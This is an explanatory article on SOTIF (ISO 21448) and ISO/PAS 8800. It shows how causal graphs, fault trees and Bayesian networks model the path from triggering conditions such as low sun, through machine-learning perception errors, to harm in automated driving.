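# Causal models of risk from machine learning in automated driving under the SOTIF standard

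## SOTIF and the path from a triggering condition to harm

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of road-vehicle safety that deals with harm from a vehicle whose parts all work as designed. It matters most for driver assistance and automated driving, where software has to interpret the car's surroundings using cameras, radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor). Much of this software relies on machine learning, which means developers fit it to large collections of examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Such a component can perform badly in fog or at dusk even if it has no defect in the usual sense. Engineers use causal models of risk, which are diagrams with probabilities attached, to trace how such conditions lead to component errors, how those errors change the vehicle's behaviour, and how likely people are to get hurt as a result.

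Suppose an automated car approaches a junction on a winter afternoon, with the sun just above the road, as a cyclist crosses from the right. Glare washes out most of the cyclist's outline in the camera image. The object detector, trained mostly on images with better light, misses the cyclist, and the car keeps its speed. A workshop inspecting the car afterwards would find nothing to repair, because the lens is clean, the wiring is sound, and the program ran as its developers wrote it.

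The case is an illustration, but its elements are ordinary. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) lists glare among the conditions engineers should examine, and *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) mentions direct sunlight that makes lane markings unrecognisable.

### Faults and insufficiencies

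ISO 21448 defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the specification or performance of a system that works without a fault. The older standard ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. It is based on the assumption that the car would be safe if it did what its developers intended, so it covers a cracked solder joint in the camera but not a cyclist missed by a system without a fault, which falls under ISO 21448.

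Removing the fault, the usual remedy, works less well for perception errors. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They give the example of a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No perception system meets this requirement with certainty. Developers can lower the error rate, but intensive testing will always reveal some combination of circumstances in which the system fails. It is therefore useful to ask how often it fails, under which conditions, and with what consequences.

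### The chain in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 breaks the path to harm into steps, and the rest of the field has taken over its vocabulary.

The path starts with the functional insufficiency, which is present from the design stage. It may be an insufficiency of specification, such as requirements that omit an uncommon road sign, or a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor's limited range. In the cyclist's case, it is the detector's poor recognition of low-contrast outlines. This weakness may have no effect for years.

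A triggering condition activates the insufficiency while the car is driving. ISO defines it as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, where a scenario is a sequence of traffic scenes over time. Low sun is one candidate, but triggers are not limited to weather and light. Conrad and Schildbach describe a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. This causes no problem on a straight road, but on a curve the radar detects a slower car ahead too late. Misuse can also be a trigger, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town. ISO calls a condition a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it can initiate such a reaction. The wider term "influencing factor" covers any variable of the environment, the traffic or the system that may affect performance. The height of the sun is an influencing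 factor on every drive, but it is a triggering condition only where it activates an insufficiency.

When an insufficiency in one element of the system is activated, that element produces an output insufficiency. Here it is a false negative, because the camera misses a cyclist who is present. If the radar detects the cyclist and the car brakes based on the radar alone, the camera's miss does no harm by itself. ISO would call the camera's insufficiency multiple-point, meaning that it leads to danger only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere. If the car relies on the camera alone, the insufficiency is single-point.

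Hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm, such as late braking or braking for no reason. The hazard is the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates, for example a collision with whoever is in the car's path. It becomes a hazardous event only in a scenario where it can hurt someone. A needless emergency stop is hazardous behaviour even on an empty road, but it becomes a hazardous event when a lorry is close behind. In a hazardous event, people may still avert harm, for example if the driver brakes or a cyclist swerves. Harm follows if nobody gains control in time. A driver who has fallen asleep while using a system that needs supervision does not trigger the error but cannot intervene, so ISO keeps such "indirect" misuse separate from the triggering conditions.

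ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, so every step in the chain affects the risk. A later section gives the formula.

### Known and unknown scenarios

Developers can only work on a triggering condition they know about. ISO 21448 therefore sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers the areas as follows.

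| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

SOTIF work aims to reduce the risk from both hazardous areas. The junction scenario is unknown and hazardous until a test drive or an analysis exposes the problem with low sun. It is then known, and a better detector or a second sensor may make it harmless. Nobody can count the scenarios that are still unknown, so developers have to estimate their risk indirectly.

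### What the standard asks for

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the work that ISO 21448 requires. Developers first specify the function and look for hazardous behaviours of the vehicle. They may set a behaviour aside only if every hazard it can cause is generally controllable or harmless. For the others, they define an acceptance criterion for how much risk may remain. They then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If the system's response is not acceptable, they change the function or restrict its use and start again from the specification. Once the design looks acceptable, they test it in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. They use the evidence to argue for release. After release, they monitor the vehicles, partly to check their earlier estimate of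 risk.

The standard's example of an acceptance criterion concerns automatic emergency braking, which sometimes brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. This false braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between these collisions is the distance that all vehicles cover in a year divided by the number of collisions, and a safety factor can make the criterion stricter. Developers may also argue from other principles, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable or requiring the system to prevent more harm than it causes. They use the criterion to derive a validation target that the system either meets or fails, such as a fixed distance without any hazardous behaviour.

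ISO 21448 recommends a list of analyses for finding triggering conditions. Conrad and Schildbach considered ten of them relevant to a trajectory planner, the module that computes the path a car will follow. The ten include analyses of the system architecture, extreme parameter values, field experience, and the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a driving system is designed to operate. In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Koopmann, Putze and colleagues (2022) also name two classical techniques: fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an unwanted event to combinations of causes, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions.

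These methods produce long lists. Conrad and Schildbach identified about 40 triggering conditions for their planner, from wrong-way drivers to gusts on a bridge. They brainstormed some and took others from the literature, and for many of these others they could not tell without simulation or road tests whether the condition would disrupt the planner or some other part of the car. The lists also depend on what the analysts can think of. Adee and Gansch (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, point out that ISO 21448 gives a non-exhaustive list of scenario factors but no concrete method for finding new triggering conditions.

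The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), was still current in June 2026, with the status "to be revised". DIN, the German standards body, gives the start date of the revision as 14 October 2025 in its entry *Road vehicles*. ISO lists the second edition, under the French title *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, as a newly registered project.

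### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

ISO 21448 applies to machine learning but gives limited guidance on it. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to the AI elements of a vehicle. It is a publicly available specification, which is a preliminary kind of standard. It contains a causal model of the sources of functional insufficiencies in an AI system, and uses the model to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. It also covers the life cycle of data sets, the testing of AI components and their supervision in operation. Hazard analysis is left to the vehicle-level standards. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks.

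Werling and colleagues build on ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into a tolerable error rate for the AI component. ISO 21448 calls for that translation at Level 3 and above, but they find it vague about how to do this. Causal risk models are one attempt to provide a method.

ISO likewise listed the 2024 specification as current but due for revision in June 2026. A series of full standards is to follow. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which covers the series' general requirements, and a companion part on vocabulary and concepts entered ISO's work programme on 7 October 2026.

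### Why test mileage is not enough

The most direct way to show that a car meets its acceptance criterion would be to drive it until the statistics suffice. Betschinske and colleagues take the calculation from an annex of ISO 21448. It assumes that hazardous behaviours occur independently of each other and at a constant average rate per kilometre. Let *A* be the highest acceptable rate, and let α be the tolerated probability that a system worse than this passes by luck. A system with exactly the rate *A* covers a distance τ without any event with probability e^(−Aτ). Setting this equal to α gives the distance that the cars must drive without a single event:

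τ = −ln(α) / A

For α = 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the test distance is about three times the acceptable average distance between events. If, for illustration, the criterion allowed one event per 100 million kilometres, the test would take 300 million kilometres. A hundred cars that each cover 100,000 kilometres a year would need 30 years. The test fails if one event occurs, and under this scheme engineers may not make up for it by driving further. If they modify the system, they have to start a new test. The result holds only if the test routes and conditions represent later use.

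Werling and colleagues call this the "Approval Trap". It is much less severe at Level 2, where the supervising driver catches most errors, so the tolerable failure rate is higher. Their example is one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours, which a field test can demonstrate. At Level 3 and above, the driver can no longer be relied on to catch errors, and the tolerable rate is too low to demonstrate with road tests alone.

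Modelling a system's components can reduce the testing needed to estimate how often the system fails. In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If the sensors fail independently, these data give a probability of about 1.1 in 100,000 that the car does not react. Testing the car only as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

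The estimated reduction in risk depends almost entirely on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles, but heavy rain can degrade all of them. If the third sensor missed whenever the second did, the car would fail to react in roughly 2 of 1,000 encounters, nearly 200 times the first estimate. Knowing which conditions affect several sensors at once is therefore more useful than measuring each sensor's error rate more precisely.

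Road testing also remains necessary. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten approaches to reducing it and found that all had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could replace it entirely. Simulation helps, but Conrad and Schildbach note that there are too many combinations of extreme values for their planner to simulate them all, and propose examining the values only in pairs. Engineers have to choose which conditions to examine first, so they need to estimate how much each one contributes to the risk.

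### A causal network with two nodes

The chain in ISO 21448 does not supply such an estimate. Neurohr observes that it is a linear sequence of events, which experts can analyse in words but which causes problems when they try to attach probabilities. For example, low sun can blind the camera and also dazzle the driver who should step in, so it acts at two points of the chain at once.

A causal graph, a diagram of variables and arrows without loops, can represent this. An arrow means a possible direct causal influence, and one variable may have several arrows leaving it. In a causal Bayesian network, each variable also has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for each combination of states of its direct causes. The smallest useful example has two variables and one arrow, from "low sun" to "detector misses cyclist". Suppose that the sun is low in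 5% of encounters with cyclists. The first variable has no cause in the graph, so its table needs only this number. The table for the second, also with invented numbers, has two rows.

| Low sun | Detector misses cyclist | Detector finds cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10% | 90% |
| No | 1% | 99% |

The overall probability of a miss is the average of the two rows, weighted by how often each occurs: 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0145, or 1.45%. The network can also be used to calculate the share of misses that occur in low sun, which is 0.005 / 0.0145, or about 34%. Low sun makes a miss ten times as likely, but about two thirds of misses happen without it because low sun is rare. An engineer who wants to reduce the total number of misses needs to know both how much low sun raises the probability of a miss and what share of misses occur in low sun.

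In larger networks too, the probability of any complete combination of states is the product of one entry from each table. In Neurohr's example with five variables, if each variable has two states, a full list of joint probabilities requires 31 separate numbers, whereas the tables of his graph require 18. The saving grows quickly with more variables, provided each has few direct causes. It comes from leaving out arrows, and each omission is an assumption that may be wrong.

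The network is causal because its arrows represent cause and effect. Koopmann and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian networks and causal models use the same kind of graph to represent variables and their dependencies. An ordinary Bayesian network with the arrow reversed, from the miss to the sun, could reproduce every probability in the example. Only the causal version predicts the result of an intervention such as shading the camera. That result can differ from what observation suggests when a confounder, a common cause of both variables, is present. Engineers could not determine the arrow's direction from data on these two variables alone. They draw it from the sun to the miss because they know that missing a cyclist does not affect the sun's position.

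## Building the causal graph

Building the graph with low sun and a missed cyclist required only common knowledge. A graph for a whole vehicle can have dozens of variables, and engineers have to justify each variable, each arrow and each arrow they leave out. Hazard analysis is a natural place to start because it already links conditions on the road to hazardous vehicle behaviour.

### Hazard analysis as a source of variables

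System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats the vehicle as a set of control loops, in which controllers send commands to actuators, such as the brakes, and receive feedback from sensors. Analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. The controller may fail to give the command, give the wrong one, give it too early or too late, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The analysts then record what could cause each unsafe command.

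Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a Level 4 vehicle, which must operate within its ODD without a driver as a fallback. They limited the analysis to one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and two hazardous behaviours that could cause it: failing to stop for someone in the vehicle's lane and leaving the lane towards someone nearby. They found 14 unsafe commands and set aside two that depended on errors by a remote human operator. For the other twelve, they wrote 103 causal scenarios. In one, the motion controller gives no brake command because the vehicle estimates its own movement badly. Only 55 of the 103 scenarios could involve a triggering condition. Most of the others resulted from broken control units or communication networks, which fall under ISO 26262.

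The team then matched the 55 scenarios with 18 triggering conditions and recorded, for every match, the functional insufficiency that connects the two. One of these conditions is low sun, which can blind the sensors. If the perception system is not robust enough against this, the vehicle works with wrong information and reacts too late to a person ahead. An engineer can copy such an entry into a causal graph almost directly, as a path from low sun through the sensor data and the brake command to the vehicle's failure to stop.

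Some conditions belonged to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions. The analysis therefore already has the many-to-many links of a graph, but it has no arrows between conditions. Graubohm and colleagues counted rainfall and a wet road as separate conditions, which is sensible in a list, but a causal graph needs an arrow from rainfall to the wet road. Without that arrow or a common cause linking the two, the model would imply that roads are no more likely to be wet when it rains.

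STPA also relies on analysts to supply the hazards, and if they forget a hazardous behaviour, the analysis misses every scenario that leads to it. Graubohm and colleagues still found the procedure more systematic than brainstorming, because it works towards specific hazards and depends less on the ideas of individual experts. They left open how to check that such an analysis is thorough and whether it scales, given that one hazard had already produced 103 scenarios. *AV-SLAF*, a framework that combines STPA with cause trees, yielded 84 pairs of performance limitations and triggering conditions in a case study on autonomous port vehicles, but only a partial cause tree for the planning and control module.

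Analysts who pool such lists also need to agree on what their terms mean. An ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, helps with this. Koopmann and colleagues use a six-layer scheme for driving scenes: the road network, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. In a master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, Wan (2025) added functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres to an ontology of scenes and built a tool that generates triggering conditions from it.

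An ontology supplies candidate variables and keeps their names consistent, but it does not determine which causal arrows to draw between them. For example, it may include a parked van between the car and a cyclist. Someone still has to make and defend the causal claim that the van makes the car more likely to fail to detect the cyclist.

### Fault trees and dependent conditions

A fault tree connects an unwanted event at the top, such as a collision with a cyclist, to its causes through gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the causes below it occur, while an OR gate requires just one. The basic events at the bottom have known or estimated probabilities, which engineers use to calculate the probability of the top event. They can also find the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event.

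Classical fault trees contain only faults inside the system, so they omit environmental conditions such as low sun. In 2020, Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues included these conditions in a method that covers both functional safety and SOTIF. Their trees add an inhibit gate, which passes a weakness upwards only if a certain environmental condition holds. For instance, the detector's poor recognition of low-contrast outlines would lead to a miss only in low sun. Analysts work down the tree component by component to the sensors, then use their knowledge of each sensor type to look for conditions that could disturb it, such as raindrops and glare for a camera or reflections from metal for a radar. The team developed the method on a conceptual system for German motorways, with speeds up to 130 km/h.

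A fault tree for a whole vehicle soon becomes hard to maintain. Component fault trees divide it into modules that engineers can reuse. Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations*, note that these trees rely on subjective assumptions about how failures spread, and check the trees by simulating the effects of errors. Zeller's component fault and deficiency trees (2022) add triggering conditions to the modules. Fault trees can also include causes in the learning process. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, trace the unintended activation of a hands-off driving function to a learning problem in the perception software.

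Fault trees work poorly when the conditions at the bottom depend on each other. Suppose a van hides a cyclist, the car sees the cyclist late and brakes hard, and another vehicle is close behind. A rear-end collision requires both the hidden cyclist and the close follower, so an analyst would join the two with an AND gate. But dense traffic makes both more likely. For illustration, assume traffic is dense in 20% of encounters.

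| | Dense traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Van hides cyclist | 30% | 5% |
| Vehicle close behind | 40% | 5% |

Across all encounters, a van hides the cyclist in 10% of cases and a vehicle is close behind in 12%. Treating the two as independent gives a 1.2% probability that both occur. If they are independent only within each kind of traffic, the correct value is 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.6%, more than twice as high.

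Safety engineers often add a common cause analysis to the fault tree to search for such dependencies. They can also place the same basic event under several branches, which works well if dense traffic always hides the cyclist. But if a cause only raises a probability from 5% to 30%, the analyst has to invent extra basic events to represent the increase, because the gates are all-or-nothing. In a causal graph, dense traffic is one variable with arrows to two others, and the percentages above go into the conditional probability tables of those two variables.

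Engineers can turn an existing fault tree into a graph without losing anything. An AND gate becomes a conditional probability table that contains only zeros and ones, and engineers can then replace some of these with more realistic values. An AND gate with three inputs needs no numbers of its own, but a table without this restriction needs eight for the same variable. A later section compares the results of the two methods numerically.

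### A graph with a context

A causal graph for something like rain would keep growing without restrictions. Rain affects tyres, sensors, drivers, pedestrians and traffic volume, and its effects differ between a motorway and a car park. Koopmann and colleagues address this by defining a causal relation as a causal graph together with a context.

The definition starts from a criticality phenomenon, an influencing factor associated with increased criticality. Criticality is roughly the combined risk to everyone in a traffic situation. The graph must contain a variable X with two values, phenomenon present and phenomenon absent, and a criticality metric φ, which is never negative and grows with the danger. No arrow leaves φ. The variables must describe properties of things in the ontology, and engineers must in principle be able to assign them values and units. Unmodelled influences enter as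 error terms, which the drawing usually omits.

X is binary because engineers want to compare outcomes with the phenomenon switched on and off. An intervention do(X=x) must set X to a definite value, such as "heavy rain" for the variable "precipitation".

The context is a set of statements about what exists in the scenario and what limits apply to it. Koopmann and colleagues' main example is reduced friction between tyres and road, which they define as a coefficient of at most 0.4. Their context requires a bend or a junction, excludes temporary changes to the road, allows any weather, and excludes other vehicles that are relevant to the car's behaviour. Each restriction simplifies the graph but reduces the number of scenarios it covers. Engineers can learn little about a bend in a traffic jam from a result for the same bend when it is empty. They would have to write a new context for the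 traffic jam and perhaps draw a new graph.

The context also limits the choice of metric. Koopmann and colleagues found 15 existing criticality metrics that met their requirements for the friction example. Since their context has no other relevant road user, they measured danger against the driving task alone. They divided the braking the task requires by the braking available, did the same for sideways acceleration, and proposed combining the two ratios. They left the details of the combination for later calibration experiments.

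### Heavy rain as an example

A simpler case in the same paper is heavy rain, with braking distance as the metric. Koopmann and colleagues start with these two variables. In a first refinement, they add two more that they suspect are relevant to the effect, along with their arrows.

Friction and speed are plausible intermediate variables between rain and braking distance. Rain lowers friction, which lengthens the braking distance. A careful driving system also slows down in rain, which shortens it. These two effects partly cancel out, so an engineer who looked only at the total might conclude that rain hardly matters. With both paths in the graph, the engineer can see that the car is safe in rain only as long as it slows down.

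Someone also has to decide how much rain counts as heavy. The American Meteorological Society sets the threshold at 7.6 mm in an hour or 0.76 mm in six minutes. Germany's national weather service sets it at 10 mm in an hour or 1.7 mm in ten minutes. Steady rain of 9 mm per hour is therefore heavy by the American definition but not by the German one, so two teams could classify the same drive differently.

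The threshold also changes the size of the effect. Suppose, with invented figures and no confounders, that a car drives 90% of the time without rain, 8% in light rain and 2% in heavy rain, and that its average braking distances in these conditions are 50, 52 and 65 metres. If only heavy rain counts as the phenomenon, the average braking distance is 65 metres with it and 50.2 metres without it, a difference of about 15 metres. If any rain counts, the averages are 54.6 and 50 metres, and the difference shrinks to less than 5 metres because most of the rain is light.

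Koopmann and colleagues warn that an extremely low threshold might make causal effects disappear. They let engineers wait to set the exact value until the graph is combined with data, and expect engineers to revise it where necessary. Engineers do need to establish from the start whether the variable can be measured. A similar trade-off applies to every continuous quantity in the graph. Finer steps represent reality in more detail, but each step adds rows to the tables, and engineers need data to fill them.

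### Structural Causal World Models

Koopmann and colleagues build each graph around one phenomenon and one metric. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a format with a wider purpose. It builds on structural causal models, in which each variable has a function in place of a probability table. The function, v = f(pa, u), calculates the variable v from its direct causes, or "parents" (pa), and a random background term (u).

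A Structural Causal World Model describes the conditions, both in the environment and inside the system, under which a system can operate safely. It combines causal dependencies with probabilities and symbolic constraints, which are explicit rules that software can check. For an automated car, the model might include a rule that forbids driving below a certain visibility, a probability distribution for the error in the car's visibility estimate, and an arrow from visibility to missed objects. Engineers could then trace a hazard back along the arrows and derive requirements for the components on the way. Zou and colleagues intend the format for any safety-critical field and illustrate it with hazard analysis and safety requirements for automated driving. Such illustrations can show that engineers are able to write these models, but not whether two teams would arrive at the same model or overlook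 fewer hazards with it.

In AI, the term "world model" usually means a learned internal representation that a system uses to predict how its surroundings will develop. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) applies the difference between observation and intervention to such models. A model may predict more collisions in poor visibility, but engineers who must justify a visibility limit need to know how a drop in visibility itself changes the risk.

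### Learning the graph from data

All the graphs so far came from experts. An algorithm can instead derive the arrows from recorded data, an approach called causal discovery. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard method. It first connects every pair of variables with an undirected line, then removes a line wherever a statistical test indicates that the two variables are independent, either outright or with other variables held fixed. In the traffic example, a hidden cyclist and a close follower are correlated across all encounters but not within dense traffic or within light traffic. The algorithm would therefore remove the line between them and keep the lines from both to traffic density.

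Finding the directions of the arrows is harder. The same data would fit a graph in which dense traffic causes both the hidden cyclist and the close follower, and a chain in which the hidden cyclist causes dense traffic, which causes the close follower. Ruling out the chain requires knowledge of traffic. The data are enough to determine the directions when two independent causes share an effect. For example, low sun and a dirty lens are independent, but among cases where the system missed a cyclist, low sun is more likely if the lens was clean. This pattern appears only if both arrows point towards the miss.

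Li and Ortiz (2026), in *teLLMe Why (Ain't Nothing but a Jam)*, apply the PC algorithm to data from dashcam videos. They split the videos into fixed-length windows and record the weather, scene type, traffic density and time for each. They forbid impossible arrows, such as one from traffic density to weather. To test how stable the result is, they rerun the algorithm on 20 random samples drawn with replacement from their data and count how often each arrow reappears.

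Twenty runs give only a coarse measure of how often an arrow appears. An arrow that would appear half the time in the long run can easily appear in 40% or 60% of them. A more serious limit is that resampling helps identify only the false arrows that arise by chance. If an unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones, a false arrow between them may well appear in all 20 runs.

Two of their case studies show how much interpretation the results need. Li and Ortiz estimated that rain lowers traffic density at urban junctions in peak hours by 0.036 on the scale they used, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.047. They also estimated that peak hours raise the density on highways in clear weather by 0.024. In both cases, the learned graph had no direct arrow from the supposed cause to traffic density. An indirect path could explain the estimated effect, but so could an unrecorded common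 cause or an arrow that the algorithm missed. Li and Ortiz offer the system as a way to generate hypotheses, and they note that dashcams do not show driver intent, the road surface or the severity of the weather.

Safety engineers prefer to draw SOTIF graphs by hand, partly because they need a graph early in development, before the vehicle has produced much data. Kramer and colleagues point out that accident databases mainly show what is dangerous for human drivers. Reflections from a crash barrier may make a radar report an object that is not there, but no human driver has ever crashed for that reason. Even large data sets contain few examples of the rare combinations that matter. The road surface and the severity of the weather are among the variables a SOTIF graph needs most, but the drone recordings of traffic that Koopmann and colleagues mention may include hardly any rain or gusts.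 An expert can also give a reason for each arrow, which an assessor can dispute, whereas an arrow learned from data is there only because no test removed it.

Hand-drawn graphs take a lot of expert time and contain only what the experts thought of. If an arrow is missing, a reader can't tell whether the experts overlooked it or left it out deliberately. An algorithm may find a link between recorded variables that nobody suspected. Koopmann and colleagues therefore have experts draw the first version and revise it against real-world data, using checks described in a later section.

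### Loops over time

A causal graph must not contain loops, but road users often influence each other. A car slows down because a cyclist swerves, and the cyclist swerves because the car is coming closer. If the car's speed and the cyclist's path are each a single variable for the whole scenario, the two variables form a loop and the usual calculations no longer work.

The standard way to avoid loops in the graph is to index each variable by time. The car's speed at one moment influences the cyclist's path at the next, which influences the car's speed at the moment after that. All arrows run forward in time, so no loop can form. The graph becomes much larger, since ten variables over five seconds in steps of a tenth of a second make 500 nodes. Engineers can usually reuse the same probability tables at every step, so the number of probabilities to estimate grows far less than the graph.

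Koopmann and colleagues propose such models for future work. In their friction example, they avoid loops by choosing a context with no other relevant vehicles. This is reasonable for a slippery bend, but it would exclude much of what happens at an urban junction. Road users also enter and leave a junction constantly, so a graph with a fixed set of variables soon stops matching the scene. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (Howard, 2024) addresses this by letting the number of vehicles in a single structural causal model change over time.

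### Two experts, two graphs

Critics may also object that a hand-drawn graph is only one expert's opinion and that another expert would have drawn it differently. Koopmann and colleagues construct an example about heavy rain, in which one graph represents reality and a second represents an expert's attempt to model it. The variables include the season, the climate region and the car's speed, and the two graphs give heavy rain different direct causes. Heavy rain is still equally frequent in both, so an engineer who checked only this frequency would miss the mistake. Measures that account for dependencies between variables do show a difference.

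Some disagreements disappear once the experts write down their contexts. If one had motorways in mind and the other city streets, both graphs may be right. When they disagree about whether an arrow exists, drawing it is usually safer. If there is no direct influence, good data will give nearly equal probabilities in the table rows that differ only in that cause. But experts cannot settle every dispute by adding an arrow, because each additional cause with two values doubles the number of rows.

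Settling a dispute about the direction of an arrow requires knowledge of the mechanism or an experiment in which engineers change one variable and watch the other. They can run the experiment in a simulation that represents the mechanism correctly, and sometimes on a proving ground. They have few options on public roads. For example, Koopmann and colleagues point out that nobody could justify producing black ice to study friction.

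Engineers can also keep both graphs and use each to rank the conditions to test. If low sun ranks first in both, they can resolve the dispute later. If the order changes, they know which arrow to investigate first.

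## Representing the insufficiencies of machine-learning components

A causal graph with a single arrow from low sun to a missed cyclist omits the steps inside the car. Stray light in the lens lowers the contrast of the camera image. The detector, a neural network, scores each region of the image that might show a cyclist and reports an object only where the score exceeds a threshold. Low sun reduces the cyclist's score by an amount that depends on what the network learned from its training images. A tracker combines the reports from successive images into one moving object, a prediction module estimates where that object will go, and the planner decides whether to brake. Engineers can use a graph without these steps to predict how often the car misses cyclists in low sun, but they need more detail to reduce the number of misses.

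### Types of output error

The planner acts only on the data it receives, so these data determine which errors a model has to distinguish. The planner that Conrad and Schildbach analysed receives a new list of surrounding objects every 50 milliseconds. Each entry contains an object's class, position, velocity and heading, and a prediction of its movement over the next six seconds. Any of these can be wrong, and the list can also omit a real object or include one that does not exist.

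Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, catalogued such errors from 32 public videos of road tests, totalling just over ten hours. They compared the real surroundings in each video with the scene on the car's display and found errors in 71 driving scenarios. They judged 62 of these critical to safety, because a collision or another hazardous situation could have followed if the driver had not taken over or other road users had behaved differently. Their catalogue has 16 types of error, including wrong maps and violations of traffic rules. Five types concern the objects around the car.

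| Error | Example | Possible behaviour of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A crossing cyclist is absent from the list | It does not brake |
| Ghost object | A reflection appears as a vehicle | It brakes for no reason |
| Wrong class | A cyclist appears as a pedestrian | It expects the cyclist to move at walking pace |
| Wrong position or size | The vehicle ahead appears larger than it is | It brakes or swerves suddenly |
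| Wrong predicted path | An oncoming truck seems about to cross the car's path | It makes a needless emergency stop |

Fu and colleagues observed the errors with the cyclist, the oversized vehicle and the truck when they ran three driving systems in a simulated urban junction. Missed objects made up 23 of the 42 errors there. This share is weak evidence about real traffic, since 17 of the 23 came from openpilot, a system for motorways.

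A single variable with the states "correct" and "wrong" would hide differences that matter for safety. Suppose engineers lower the detector's threshold, and in 1,000 scenes missed cyclists fall from 10 to 5 while false detections rise from 10 to 15. The car would hit fewer cyclists and brake more often for no reason, but the model would show no change because the total number of errors is still 20.

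Outcomes that exclude each other can be states of one variable, such as "found" and "missed" for a particular cyclist. The detector can assign a cyclist both the wrong class and the wrong position, so class and position need separate nodes, which apply only if the detector found the cyclist. The predicted path also needs its own node, with an arrow from the class, because the prediction module will underestimate a cyclist's speed if the detector classifies them as a pedestrian. A ghost, which is a detection of an object that isn't there, cannot be a state of the cyclist's node because it can appear on an empty road.

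### Causes in data and training

Fu and colleagues sorted errors by the system's output partly because tracing their root causes requires detailed knowledge of its hardware and software. Developers have this knowledge of their own systems, and *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) provides a causal chain they can use to trace errors. The chain starts earlier than the one in ISO 21448, with a cause such as limited training data that leaves an insufficiency in the trained model. It also includes a post-processing step that may catch the model's error, for example by checking whether a pedestrian has moved implausibly fast. If this step does not compensate well enough, the system fails and may act unsafely.

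The causal model in ISO/PAS 8800 also has a cause-and-effect chain, along with a set of root cause classes. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a certification company's introduction to the document, illustrates the chain with a case in which the developers' specification of the training data omits a type of animal, so the network is trained without examples of it. The presence of such an animal on the road is the triggering condition, and the network fails to detect the animal or misclassifies it. In a causal graph, the incomplete specification would be a cause of the gap in the data.

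Gaps also occur within familiar classes. The training data for the detector in the junction example included many cyclists, but few in low sun. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), which derives criteria for AI explanation methods from the safety standards, links the completeness and representativeness of data sets to specific clauses of ISO/PAS 8800. These two properties can conflict, because a training set that mirrors real traffic contains few images of rare conditions, and the detector may perform worst in those conditions. Burton lists a balanced training set as a remedy for poor generalisation, meaning poor performance on inputs unlike the training examples.

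Errors in the labels are harder to notice. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) lists class labels, class distributions and coverage of the input space among the concerns specific to AI. Suppose annotators overlook cyclists in strong glare. The network then learns to treat such cyclists as background, and if the same annotators label the test images, the test will count these misses as correct. A causal graph can show this with two arrows from the labelling process, one to the detector's errors and one to the measured error rate.

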